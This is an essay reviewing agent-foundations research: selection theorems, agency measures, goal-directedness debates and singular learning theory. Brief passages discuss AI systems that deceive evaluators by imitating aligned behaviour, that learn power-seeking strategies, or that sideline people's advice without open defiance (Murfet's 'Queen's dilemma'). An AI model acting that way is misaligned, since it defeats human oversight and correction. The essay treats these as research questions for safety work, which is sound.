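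There are 10 possible histories at the first step, 100 at the second and 10²⁰ at the twentieth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰ in all. At a billion rows a second, filling in a table with one row per history would take about 3,500 years. Each row needs two bits to pick one of four actions, so the table takes 2.2 × 10²⁰ bits. A neural network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the table is about 14 million times larger. Each extra step makes the table ten times larger.

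Without a limit on size, agent-like behaviour does not imply agent-like structure. A lookup table can match any policy for any fixed number of steps, so no standard of performance over that period can rule out tables. With a limit of, say, 10¹³ bits, the complete table would not fit, and a robot that performs as well must get its moves from something more compact.

The limit has to apply to the policy as built, not to its description complexity, because a short program can produce the whole table by running a planner on every history and recording the results.

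Ruling out the lookup table still leaves programs that aren't agents. A table of sums for every pair of ten-digit numbers also needs 10²⁰ rows, but the addition method taught in school replaces the whole table and involves no goal or search. Similarly, a robot can get out of any maze without loops by keeping its left hand on the wall. The kind of program that can replace a table depends on the regularities in the task, so inferring agent-like structure requires tasks varied enough that no simple method handles them all.

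Garrabrant responded to the table differently, suggesting that producing it might require an agent. The engineer's table did require one, but that agent is outside the system we wanted to know about. An inspector who found the table in a robot would learn that a planner had once existed, but would find no world model or goal in the robot.

### What Altair's formalization specifies

A size limit is a main ingredient of *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which Alex Altair published in 2024 after leading a team of six at the research programme AI Safety Camp. In Altair's setting, a policy receives an observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action. The environment then receives the action, updates its own state and outputs the next observation. The formalization runs every policy in every environment and discards the policies that do badly or are too long.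 Altair asks how agent-like the remaining policies must be.

| Ingredient | What the formalization specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment class | Many possible worlds that share one set of states | Which worlds, and how likely each is |
| Policy class | Policies with internal structure and a length, including tables and utility maximizers | How to describe structure so that trained networks fit in |
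| Performance | One number for how well a policy has done across all environments by time t | The formula, though expected utility is the natural choice |
| Degree of structure | A number S, equal to 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a table | How to calculate S for anything else |

The result Altair hopes for is a function f such that

S(π) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ)

for every policy π that is no longer than ℓ bits and whose performance after t steps is within ε of the ideal. Someone who knew how many parameters a network has, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least agent structure it can have. Ideally f would approach 1 as the running time grows, the shortfall in performance shrinks to zero, and the length limit falls towards the length of an actual agent. The limit can't fall further than that, or no good policy would be short enough to pass.

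The inequality is true but useless when f is 0, and nobody has yet proved it for a better f. Altair says it isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it are undefined. The limit might be positive but less than 1, or it might not exist, since the answer could depend on which quantity changes fastest. There might also be a family of policies that perform perfectly without any agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

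The length limit may also favour search because it ignores computing time, which companies have to consider when they build AI. In the board-game example used to illustrate Kosoy's measure, the shortest program that played well was the 600-bit search. It meets a limit on length, but it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to choose a move, so it could never finish a game. Trained networks can store an enormous number of patterns but have only a fraction of a second to produce each word. A theorem about them would therefore have to limit computing time as well as length, which might well favour memorized shortcuts over search.

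### A theorem that excludes tables

Altair mentions another way to exclude tables, by enlarging the set of environments until the table runs out of rows. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, from Dovetail's research fellowship, turns this idea into a theorem.

Imagine a delivery robot in a town that adds a ring of new streets every year. The new streets add starting points and destinations, and the old ones remain. The robot's performance is the sum of its chances of success over every pair of starting point and destination. The theorem is about how fast this sum grows as the town expands, a rate the post calls *robustness*.

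Suppose the robot's table covers 1,000 combinations, and the robot turns left in every other situation. As the town grows, the robot does no better on new deliveries than one that always turns left. The post proves this for every finite table with a default action. If always turning left completes no new deliveries, the robot's total never rises above 1,000.

A policy whose performance grows faster than that of *every* single-action policy therefore can't be a table. The post assumes that each policy is a machine with finitely many states. The machine reads the history and the goal one symbol at a time, then outputs the action attached to the state it ends in. The post shows that a robust machine must map infinitely many different inputs to each of at least two actions. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by passing through loops, so it must be using some pattern that its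 inputs share.

This result lets us infer structure from behaviour, but very little of it. A thermostat with one state for "cold" and one for "warm" already has that much, because many different histories end in a cold reading and many others in a warm one. According to the post, the result is far from enough to justify calling a policy an agent.

The comparison of growth rates also ignores constant factors. Suppose a robot that always turns left completes one delivery in every hundred, however large the town gets. Its total grows in proportion to the number of deliveries, as a perfect robot's does, but a hundredth as fast. By this definition the perfect robot is no more robust than the one that turns left, so the theorem implies nothing about the perfect robot's structure. The paper suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might lead to world models or search, and this example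 gives another reason to look for such assumptions.

### Flint's objections

Alex Flint raised two kinds of objection to Wentworth's version. One is that some things steer the world without a world model. A virus can make a whole population cough. A program that exploits a flaw in an operating system can take over computers across the internet without any planning. An animal species can spread across a continent and change it.

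Adam Jermyn replied that the virus and the program don't steer *robustly*. People develop immunity to the virus or invent vaccines, and somebody patches the flaw that the program exploits. An agent with a world model could look for another flaw. Another commenter, Eigil Rischel, argued that a computer is very unlikely to contain such a program unless a person put it there, and the person does have a world model. Flint answered that a person is far more complicated than the program, so by that reasoning a person is even less likely to arise by chance.

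Jermyn's reply is better, and Wentworth had meant to require robustness from the start. But neither Jermyn nor Flint had a clear answer for the spreading species. Natural selection does adapt when conditions change, and one can say that DNA stores a model of the world and that breeding over generations amounts to very short-sighted planning. Jermyn suspected that the need for so many caveats may mean these are the wrong concepts.

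Flint's other objection concerns whether a planner's parts must be separate. Suppose a robot is choosing where to wait on a street for a van. It has two models, one in which the van stops at the 2-metre mark and one in which it stops at the 8-metre mark, and past observations make the second three times as likely. An ordinary planner would first work out the probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, and then choose the place with the lowest average squared distance from the van:

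0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5

Flint's program never computes the robot's overall beliefs. It picks a model at random, scores it against the observations and moves the waiting place slightly towards that model's stopping point, by an amount that depends on the score. Then it discards the score and repeats. The waiting place settles around 6.5 metres, where the pull in one direction (0.25 × 4.5) equals the pull in the other (0.75 × 1.5). Between rounds, the program stores only the observations and the current waiting place, so an inspector would find no record of the robot's beliefs in its memory.

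One reader wondered whether the program must still do its modelling separately, since it has to score the models somehow. That is partly right, because the program still contains code for generating and scoring models. But Wentworth's definition requires a world model that the search can query, and this program models and plans in the same step. The program is also short, so Altair's length limit wouldn't exclude it. It generally needs more computation than an ordinary planner, though, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. As with the board game, computing time seems to matter more than length.

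Flint gave one reason to expect such a result, using the example of a factory that builds simple robots, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource and makes more like them the next day. It is hard to say where this system's world model is. Its engineers could speed it up by training a predictor of how well each design will do, then searching for designs with good predictions. This speedup would introduce a clear world model, the predictor, and clear planning, the search. Flint nonetheless suspected that this is one architecture among several, and that natural processes may use others.

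He also pointed out that agent structure doesn't guarantee agent-like behaviour. A general-purpose planner connected to real sensors and motors would achieve very little if it were too slow to act in time.

### Whether goal-directedness is in the behaviour or the structure

Dovetail argues that either answer to the agent structure problem would help with safety. If agent-like behaviour mostly does imply agent-like structure, we could put a limit on how agentic a system is by observing its behaviour. If it doesn't, some systems could perform well in a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail concludes that these would be less dangerous. But a lookup table copied from a dangerous planner would do the same harm as the planner until its rows ran out. The alignment researchers Adam Shimi and Richard Ngo disagreed about whether structure matters in itself.

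Shimi argued that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour. People want the concept so they can predict whether a system will be safe and competitive, and safety and competitiveness depend only on what the system does. Two systems that act identically in every possible environment should therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. Engineers would still examine the internals, but only to work out the behaviour.

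Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will throw a punch, but anger is an internal state, and Ngo expected that a behavioural definition would miss much of it. People can pretend to be angry, or be angry and do nothing. Ngo's example from AI was AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. The full system searches through possible games, while one of its networks, used alone, still plays very well without searching. It would be hard to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which is which helps to predict their moves in new positions.

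Ngo also doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without doing basically the same thinking. The only exception would be an impossibly large lookup table, and Ngo thought such a remote case shouldn't shape everyday concepts. Another commenter pointed out a gap in Shimi's reasoning. Even if safety depends only on behaviour, and goals *cause* behaviour, it doesn't follow that behaviour defines goals.

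In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called some of his earlier ideas confused and took a milder position. He still wanted a clearer account of which behaviours goal-directed systems show, and observed that even a structural definition would have to imply something about behaviour. He accepted that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowing its structure. A reader objected that a goal-directed system could imitate almost any behaviour for a while to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it.

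That reply is correct if we consider everything a system would ever do, as Shimi's definition does. Ngo's examples concern people who have seen only part of that behaviour, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Ngo's situation is the relevant one for safety testing, because evaluators never see a system's complete behaviour and "eventually" may be too late.

Structure is difficult to characterize because theorists may disagree about what the parts are. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives an example from computer science. A deterministic machine can emulate a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. Classifying the emulator by its behaviour therefore gives a different answer from classifying it by its mechanism. Sara Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory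 of how people are approximately rational has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the person into different parts.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts a similar result for behaviour. It interprets a system as an agent using only the system's external behaviour, and predicts that one system will generally have many such interpretations. If Aronowitz is right, a theorem that identifies *the* parts of an agent from its performance will need a further principle for choosing among equally good descriptions, perhaps a limit on length or computing time.

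### Six systems compared

Selection theorems and agency measures give quite different information about the same system. Nobody has calculated Kosoy's measure for any of these six, so the entries in the third column are estimates.

| System | What selection theorems imply | What a measure would probably give | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Different responses to hot and cold | Close to zero | Whether its designers count as part of it |
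| Lookup table | Size limits or new situations exclude it | The same score as the planner it copies | What is inside it |
| Chess program | Very little | A high score for winning, if computing time counts | Whether it searches |
| Financial market | No cycles, but perhaps several utility functions | Depends on what counts as its actions | Whose goals it has |
| Base language model | Memory of whatever helps prediction | A high score for prediction at most | Whether it plans when it writes |
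| Language model trained on long tasks | Information about how its actions change things | A high score for listed goals it pursues well | Its other goals, and how they fit together |

The thermostat is the easiest case. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the usual argument that it isn't an agent because it only reacts and has no internal process for evaluating alternatives. The paper takes this as evidence that behaviour isn't enough to judge agency. But Kosoy's measure also rules out the thermostat, using behaviour alone, because the thermostat's policy is hardly more complex than its goal. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues excludes it too, unless its designers are included.

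The two approaches conflict over the table. Kosoy's measure depends only on the policy, so a table that copied the planner forever would get the same score as the planner. A real table stops at step 20, and its score would depend on how much utility it could gain before then. A selection theorem with a size limit implies that training would never produce a table that copies the planner forever, which makes it safer to use a measure that can't tell the two apart.

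A chess program can search millions of positions or rely on a network that recognizes good ones, as AlphaGo's network does in Go. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't help distinguish these, because it applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, and a chess program has only one. Theorems about memory don't help either, because the board shows nearly everything the program needs. Kosoy's first measure would give a high score to any program that played well enough, whether or not it searched. ADAM, which ignores computing time, would give such a program a much lower score.

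Markets select among traders, since those who lose money have less to bet next time. Wentworth's argument about subagents implies that a market should avoid cycles of losing trades without necessarily acting on a single utility function. To score a market with Kosoy's measure, an evaluator must first decide what counts as the market's observations and actions, for example orders and news as observations and prices as actions. The evaluator then searches for one utility function over whole histories. Such a function could describe a market whose choices depend on its past, but only if it includes the relevant details, which lowers the score. The measure cannot show that two parts of a system have different goals.

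Selection for prediction favours base language models that carry information about whatever makes text predictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports internal representations of geography, the positions of pieces on a board and the beliefs of characters in stories. In some cases, experiments show that the model uses these representations. Researchers using the same methods have also found incoherent representations and answers that rest on patchy rules of thumb. A model can have all of these features without containing a planner.

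Some people describe such models as lookup tables. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. The theory implies that altering the rules of chess should reduce a model's performance more than a person's, because the altered game is no harder but is rare in the data. A language model can't literally be a lookup table. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, a table covering every possible sequence of 20 words would need 10⁶⁰ rows. What the theory claims therefore depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar". If problems that share only an abstract method count, a model that fits the theory could be doing quite general reasoning.

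A related dispute is about how much information a model can carry from one word to the next, which limits how far it can carry a plan it hasn't written down. A commenter on *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) objected to counting only the last word, which carries about 10 bits. Later layers can also use decisions the model made in earlier layers at previous words. The number of layers limits how many times the model can build on earlier results this way, but a network with around a hundred layers can still carry forward much more than 10 bits.

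A base model could score surprisingly high on an agency measure. If its actions are forecasts and its goal is accuracy, it resembles the board-game player, with a goal that is short to state and a policy that is hard to match. This would not show that the model has a goal about what happens in the world, so whether a high score is alarming depends on the goal behind it.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks come closest to meeting the selection theorems' assumptions. They pursue many different goals, their actions change what happens next, and training rewards success. If they succeed reliably enough, the world-model theorems imply that their policies contain information about the effects of their actions. A proof of Altair's inequality would settle whether they also have a separate planner and goal, but nobody has found one.

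Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, distinguishes two ways such models could be goal-directed. A clean system has something like a slot for a goal and general machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. A messy one pursues goals through a mix of habits and drives that mostly push in the same direction. Both could finish the same tasks, but only the clean system would have the structure that Wentworth wants to prove exists, and an inspector looking for a single stored goal could miss the messy one.

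Existing measures can score how hard a model pursues a listed goal, but they can miss an unlisted one, such as collecting useless keys, which Arghal and colleagues' model kept doing. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to determine whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. Such tests would at least address Carlsmith's distinction directly, which neither a score nor the current theorems can do.

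### What each approach needs from the other

The fifth problem in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, descriptive agent theory, is to understand which systems are agents, and what kind, without assuming a utility function in advance. Kosoy lists two applications. One is learning people's values by treating people as agents. The other is studying how agents form by accident, whether through evolution or as "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that carry out optimization of their own. She notes that Wentworth's selection theorems programme is related to the second.

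Her measure scores a policy but doesn't indicate whether training would produce it. Wentworth's programme has the opposite gap, since it needs a definition of agent-like behaviour before anyone can prove a theorem about what such behaviour requires. The description "steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their states" is promising but isn't yet a definition.

Kosoy's measure could serve as "performance" in Altair's inequality. Altair's natural choice, expected utility, scores every policy against the same utility function, and he notes that a policy which scores well may be pursuing a different but similar one. Kosoy's measure is based on the goal that best fits the policy, so it could classify such a policy as an agent without assuming that it shares its trainers' goal.

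However, the two don't fit together as they stand. Altair expects agent structure to increase as the length limit falls, but a policy's ADAM score can't be much higher than its description complexity. If the limit is 800 bits, no policy that passes can score much more than 800, however well it performs. Kosoy's first definition avoids this problem because it also counts computation. In the board-game example, an 800-bit program that trains a network and then uses it counts as 1,400 bits in total, so a short policy can still have a high score. A combined theorem would probably have to count computing time on both sides.

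Such a theorem would still describe only the policies that pass the test. Altair's filter keeps every policy that is short enough and performs well enough, but training finds some of these far more easily than others. If the agents among them were hard to reach through training, or the exceptions unusually easy, the theorem could be true but a poor description of the systems that companies build.

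## Singular learning theory and the study of trained networks

Singular learning theory is an attempt to work out which solutions training tends to find, whether or not the trained network is an agent.

### Parameters that make no difference

Suppose a model predicts the delivery robot's travel time in minutes by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a + b, and the right multiplier is 5. The model has two adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, a and b, but setting them to 2 and 3 gives the same predictions as setting them to 4 and 1. The data can determine only their sum, so counting parameters makes the model look more complex than it is.

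Neural networks have a huge amount of this kind of freedom. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) gives the example of a "dead" neuron, whose input is always too low to switch it on. The neuron always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network does. Hoogland works at Timaeus, a research organization that applies Watanabe's theory to alignment.

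Watanabe's alternative to counting parameters depends on the *loss*, the average error that training is meant to reduce. Each trained solution has a set of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

If a model has two parameters and the data fix both, the set is typically an oval. Cutting ε to a quarter cuts the oval's area to a quarter, so λ is 1. In the travel-time model, the set is a strip along the line a + b = 5. Cutting ε to a quarter halves the strip's width but doesn't change its length, so λ is 1/2. Each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and one in which it doesn't rise adds nothing.

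*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the solution. For example, measuring a weight in different units changes how steep the loss looks but not the coefficient.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over all parameter settings and updates it on n examples. Afterwards, the probability of the region around a solution with loss L is roughly proportional to

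e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

The first factor favours accurate solutions. The second comes from the volume. With n examples, the learner can't distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, and the volume of settings within 1/n of the solution's loss is about (1/n)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm, and leaving out some smaller terms, gives Watanabe's *free energy* formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

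The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 50, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 200:

| Examples (n) | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,461 | 6,742 |
| 100,000 | 50,576 | 51,303 |
| 200,000 | 100,610 | 100,441 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,691 | 492,763 |

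The simple solution is more probable until n reaches about 180,000. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 180,000 examples the simple solution is still over three million times as probable as the accurate one, but by 183,000 the accurate one is about 250,000 times as probable. The formula leaves out some terms, including the effect of the prior, which could change the value of n at which this happens.

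In classical statistics, the data determine every parameter, and λ is half the number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters would then have a coefficient of 500 million and should do badly on new data, since the expected extra error is about λ/n. Large networks do much better than this, which Hoogland attributes to their actual coefficients being far lower.

The same preference for simplicity could be dangerous. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider a case where the simple solution is misaligned and the accurate one is aligned. For example, the accurate solution might respect every exception in a long set of rules, while the simple one takes a shortcut that works in most cases. The learner would then prefer the shortcut for the first 180,000 examples, even though the intended behaviour fits the data best. Even a perfect specification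 of what people want is therefore not enough if learning stops too soon.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Even for networks with three layers, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds on λ at the most irregular points.

Researchers instead use a sampling method from Edmund Lau and colleagues. A program starts at the trained weights and takes many small, partly random steps. One pull draws it towards settings with low loss, and another draws it back to where it started. The estimate is

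λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the settings visited − loss at the trained weights)

where β controls the strength of the first pull. If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss of the settings visited is 0.525, compared with 0.490 at the trained weights, the estimate is 35. When many directions leave the loss unchanged, the program easily finds settings with low loss, so the estimate is low.

### Stages in small transformers

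If learning moves from simple solutions to complex ones, the coefficient should change when a network learns something new. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested this on a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and divided the run into stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off. Only then did they look for changes in the model's behaviour and internal parts:

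| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict each word from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four words, using word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | To keep track of which word came before each word |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier use of the current word and repeat what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In the third and fourth stages, the model develops a mechanism called an *induction circuit*. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and "Ms" appears again, the circuit helps the model predict "Okafor".

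The team also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a hidden linear rule from a few examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and always predict zero, the best guess without them, but by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000, the estimated coefficient fell. The model still improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, which the team thinks may partly explain the fall.

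These results show that changes in the coefficient tend to coincide with changes in what a network does, but not that either causes the other. Training runs from different random starting points went through similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that other networks would develop the same way.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The task was to choose the right closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. They first removed or altered parts of the model to see which mattered, and identified 26 of its 144 components as a bracket-matching circuit. They then measured, at 154 points in training, how steeply the loss rose when they changed each component's weights.

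When this steepness changed, the effect of removing the component usually changed too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this came from a trend across the whole model, since each component's steepness correlated almost as strongly (0.50) with the effect of removing a typical component. Another measure, which counts the directions that the data fix, was more specific to each component, but it barely changed as components already in the circuit grew.

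At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated coefficients tended to matter more, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. This was perhaps an unfair test, because the team had identified the circuit on artificial strings, but people would want to use the method on natural text.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual sampling method. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. Other researchers have applied the method to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion, and this problem makes it harder to know what their estimates measure.

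### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

The original theory covers learning from a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning a policy's actions affect what it learns from. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, proved a version of Watanabe's formula for this case:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes of experience, and G is the policy's regret, measured in expected reward. The theorem still applies if the learner uses experience from earlier policies, reweighted by how likely the current policy would have been to act the same way.

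The formula suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. The team tested this by training a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was always in the top left corner in four episodes out of ten, and could be anywhere in the other six. Across 25 runs, the policy usually went through three phases:

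| What the mouse does | Average coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, going through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each phase transition, regret dropped sharply and the coefficient rose. The team had chosen this mix of episodes because it produced two transitions most often. With some other settings, the second phase never appeared.

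A mouse whose training ended in the second phase would look as if it wanted to reach the corner. This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, heading for the corner is a perfect policy, and more episodes of the same kind won't change it. If the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, the data favour seeking the cheese, but the corner policy can persist for a while because it is simpler, and more training should help.

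Elliott and colleagues make a similar argument about power. An AI trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, but gathering resources first might be a simpler policy that works fairly well in all of them. Learning could therefore favour that policy even if it gets less reward. They also point out that existing safety guarantees, including Kosoy's, assume that training gets close enough to the best policy. They argue that a simpler and less safe policy could prevent this.

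The theorem requires that no episode earn more than the best policy earns *on average* from the same starting point. The windy footbridge breaks this condition. If the best policy gets across 70% of the time, it averages 0.7 crossings per attempt, and every successful attempt exceeds that average. So the theorem doesn't yet cover most environments where luck matters.

In the second half of the final phase, the coefficient slowly fell although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Unlike Kosoy's measure, the coefficient depends on how the network produces its policy. Two systems that behave identically can therefore have different coefficients, which makes the coefficient potentially useful for the agent structure problem. But we can't tell from that difference which system contains a planner.

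### From the Bayesian learner to actual training

Watanabe's Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once and can shift its belief between regions, however far apart they are. Actual training uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a single setting in the direction that reduces the loss, so it may never reach the region that the Bayesian learner would prefer.

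Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the hypothesis that a network in training goes through a sequence of solutions similar to that of a Bayesian learner as it sees more examples. One piece of evidence comes from a study of small transformers by Liam Carroll and colleagues. The networks first approached a solution that worked on new problems and later settled on one that memorized the training problems. The memorizing solution had the higher learning coefficient, so the order fits the theory.

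The falls in the coefficient fit the theory less well. The formula allows them, because a lower λ at the same loss reduces the free energy. But the theory's standard examples involve rises, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem. There is also no proven way to convert training steps into n, so nobody can use the formula to predict when a particular network will change.

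Hoogland accepts that the Bayesian account of training is incomplete, and Elliott and colleagues call its exact relation to gradient descent an open challenge. Both use singular learning theory to generate predictions, which they test on real networks. This approach is reasonable, but a proof about the Bayesian learner can't yet serve as a safety guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent.

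### Why the programme starts from data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who include Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, start from how companies try to align models today, which is by training them on examples of good behaviour, people's ratings of answers, or judgements based on written principles. All these methods change the training data, which shape the structures that form inside the model. Those structures determine how the model behaves in new situations. Two models can learn different algorithms that perform equally well in training but behave differently once deployed, so testing alone can't establish that a model is safe.

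In his talk, Hoogland argues that data matter more than the network's design, because the same design trained on different data gives completely different models, while different designs trained on the same data often learn very similar internal representations. He also points out that alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at reasoning when it uses an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and a better assistant when it uses a model of people's preferences. He concludes that alignment is "about choosing the right data".

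In this argument, "data" includes the source of rewards. The argument is less convincing for agents, because an agent's own actions determine much of what it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and list reinforcement learning as a further challenge, which the theorem of Elliott and colleagues begins to address.

We have to infer from the formalism that agency should come second, since neither the position paper nor the talk argues for that order. The formalism takes a model, data and a loss, and has no term for goals. Even in the reinforcement-learning version, regret measures how badly a policy does at the goal its designers chose and gives no information about any goal the policy itself might have.

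The position paper defines alignment as ensuring that an AI is *trying* to do what a human wants, but has no theory of what trying is. Wentworth would probably see such a theory as the missing first step. The paper's examples show how much can be studied without one. It treats instrumental convergence partly as a claim about what rational agents would want, but also as a hypothesis about which patterns in data large networks reliably pick up. Similarly, in Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", a very capable AI might learn from its data that people make comparatively poor decisions, and then sideline their advice without ever openly defying them. One can study whether a network has picked up this pattern without assuming that it has a utility function.

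Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objection that trial and error may be enough. They and Hoogland reply with the history of steam engines, which became more dangerous as engineers raised the pressure. After a steamboat boiler exploded in Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended using wrought iron, fitting safety valves and testing boilers under pressure. Engineers could do all of this without thermodynamics. The example supports having a theory eventually, but it also shows that simple precautions can help in the meantime.

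### Recognizing a goal

Even if researchers could detect every new structure in a network, they would still have to recognize which ones were goals or planners before calling them dangerous. Hoogland and colleagues accept that someone has to interpret a change after the coefficient reveals it. Ji and colleagues note that loss measurements alone can't show which computation has changed.

In the mouse experiment, the team could tell that the mouse was heading for the corner because they had described each phase in advance and measured how closely the policy matched it. They could not have inferred where the mouse was going from the coefficient's rise from 28 to 126. Nobody could confidently list the phases in advance for a language model with thousands of possible goals.

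The best reply is that safety may require only predicting what the model will do. Hoogland says interpretability must at least distinguish a model that is pretending to be aligned from one that really is, and predict how each will behave later. He proposes using the *susceptibility*, which measures how much some property of a model would change if its training data changed slightly. For example, it could measure how much counting one training example twice would change how easily users can get the model to break its rules. An evaluator could make such a prediction without deciding whether the model has a goal.

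Susceptibilities can also reveal structure before anyone has named it. Hoogland reports that susceptibilities separated the parts of a small language model's induction circuit from the model's other parts. The researchers could then interpret each group by looking at the text that affected it most.

This weakens the case for starting with a theory of agency, but it doesn't remove the need for one. Somebody still has to choose which property to measure, and a deceptive model might do harm that nobody thought to test for. Susceptibilities also describe small changes in the data, whereas the change from training to real use can be large. Hoogland suggests that further correction terms may be enough, but this is not yet clear. Researchers also have no agreed description of a planner to compare with an unfamiliar structure, whereas they already knew what an induction circuit looked like.

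The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, contains questions of both kinds. One is whether learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty or abilities, which researchers could answer with ordinary tests of behaviour. Another is whether training has phases in which the network contains an optimizer with its own goal, and whether that goal differs between phases. Answering this would require a way to recognize such a goal.

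### Kosoy's reasons for working on something else

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls deep learning theory relevant to her aims and mentions singular learning theory as an interesting approach. She does not make the field a priority because mainstream academics already give it a lot of attention and because major breakthroughs might make AI much more capable. She still thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on it if they are especially well placed and have the discipline to keep dangerous results to themselves.

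Her first reason is about where one more researcher would add most. Her second gets some support from a talk by Hoogland, who presents alignment and capabilities work as the same methods applied to different data. He hopes that researchers will eventually design training data that give a model exactly the abilities and values they want. Anyone who could do that could also use it just to make models more capable. Neither of her reasons is that the field lacks a concept of agency.

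Kosoy also sees a possible connection with her search for a "frugal" prior, which must let an agent find good policies with realistic computing power. She thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as transformers, already learn as if they had such a prior. If so, a rigorous theory of deep learning would be another way to identify it. One reviewer of her agenda expected the two programmes to help each other, especially on how learning favours simple hypotheses.

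The formulas suggest how Solomonoff's prior and singular learning theory might fit together. Solomonoff's prior gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^(−K). In singular learning theory, the penalty for complexity is a factor of n^(−λ), or 2^(−λ log₂ n). So λ log₂ n corresponds to the program length K, and Hoogland also compares the coefficient λ to program length. At 180,000 examples, the penalty is about 870 bits for the simple solution, with a coefficient of 50, and about 3,490 bits for the accurate one, with a coefficient of 200.

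Unlike a program's length, however, this penalty grows with n, the amount of data the learner has seen. The coefficient also depends on the network's design and on the data, and it doesn't measure running time, which a frugal prior would have to account for. A network of fixed size makes each prediction with a fixed amount of computation, so any solution that training finds is at least practical to run. But Kosoy also needs the agent to be able to find a good policy efficiently, and Watanabe's formula doesn't estimate how long gradient descent will take.

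## Natural abstractions and the priority of concepts

A change in the learning coefficient can show that a network has learned something, but not what the new structure represents. In his natural abstractions programme, Wentworth starts instead with the environment and asks which of its features any mind that studies it is likely to represent.

### Summaries that many minds would use

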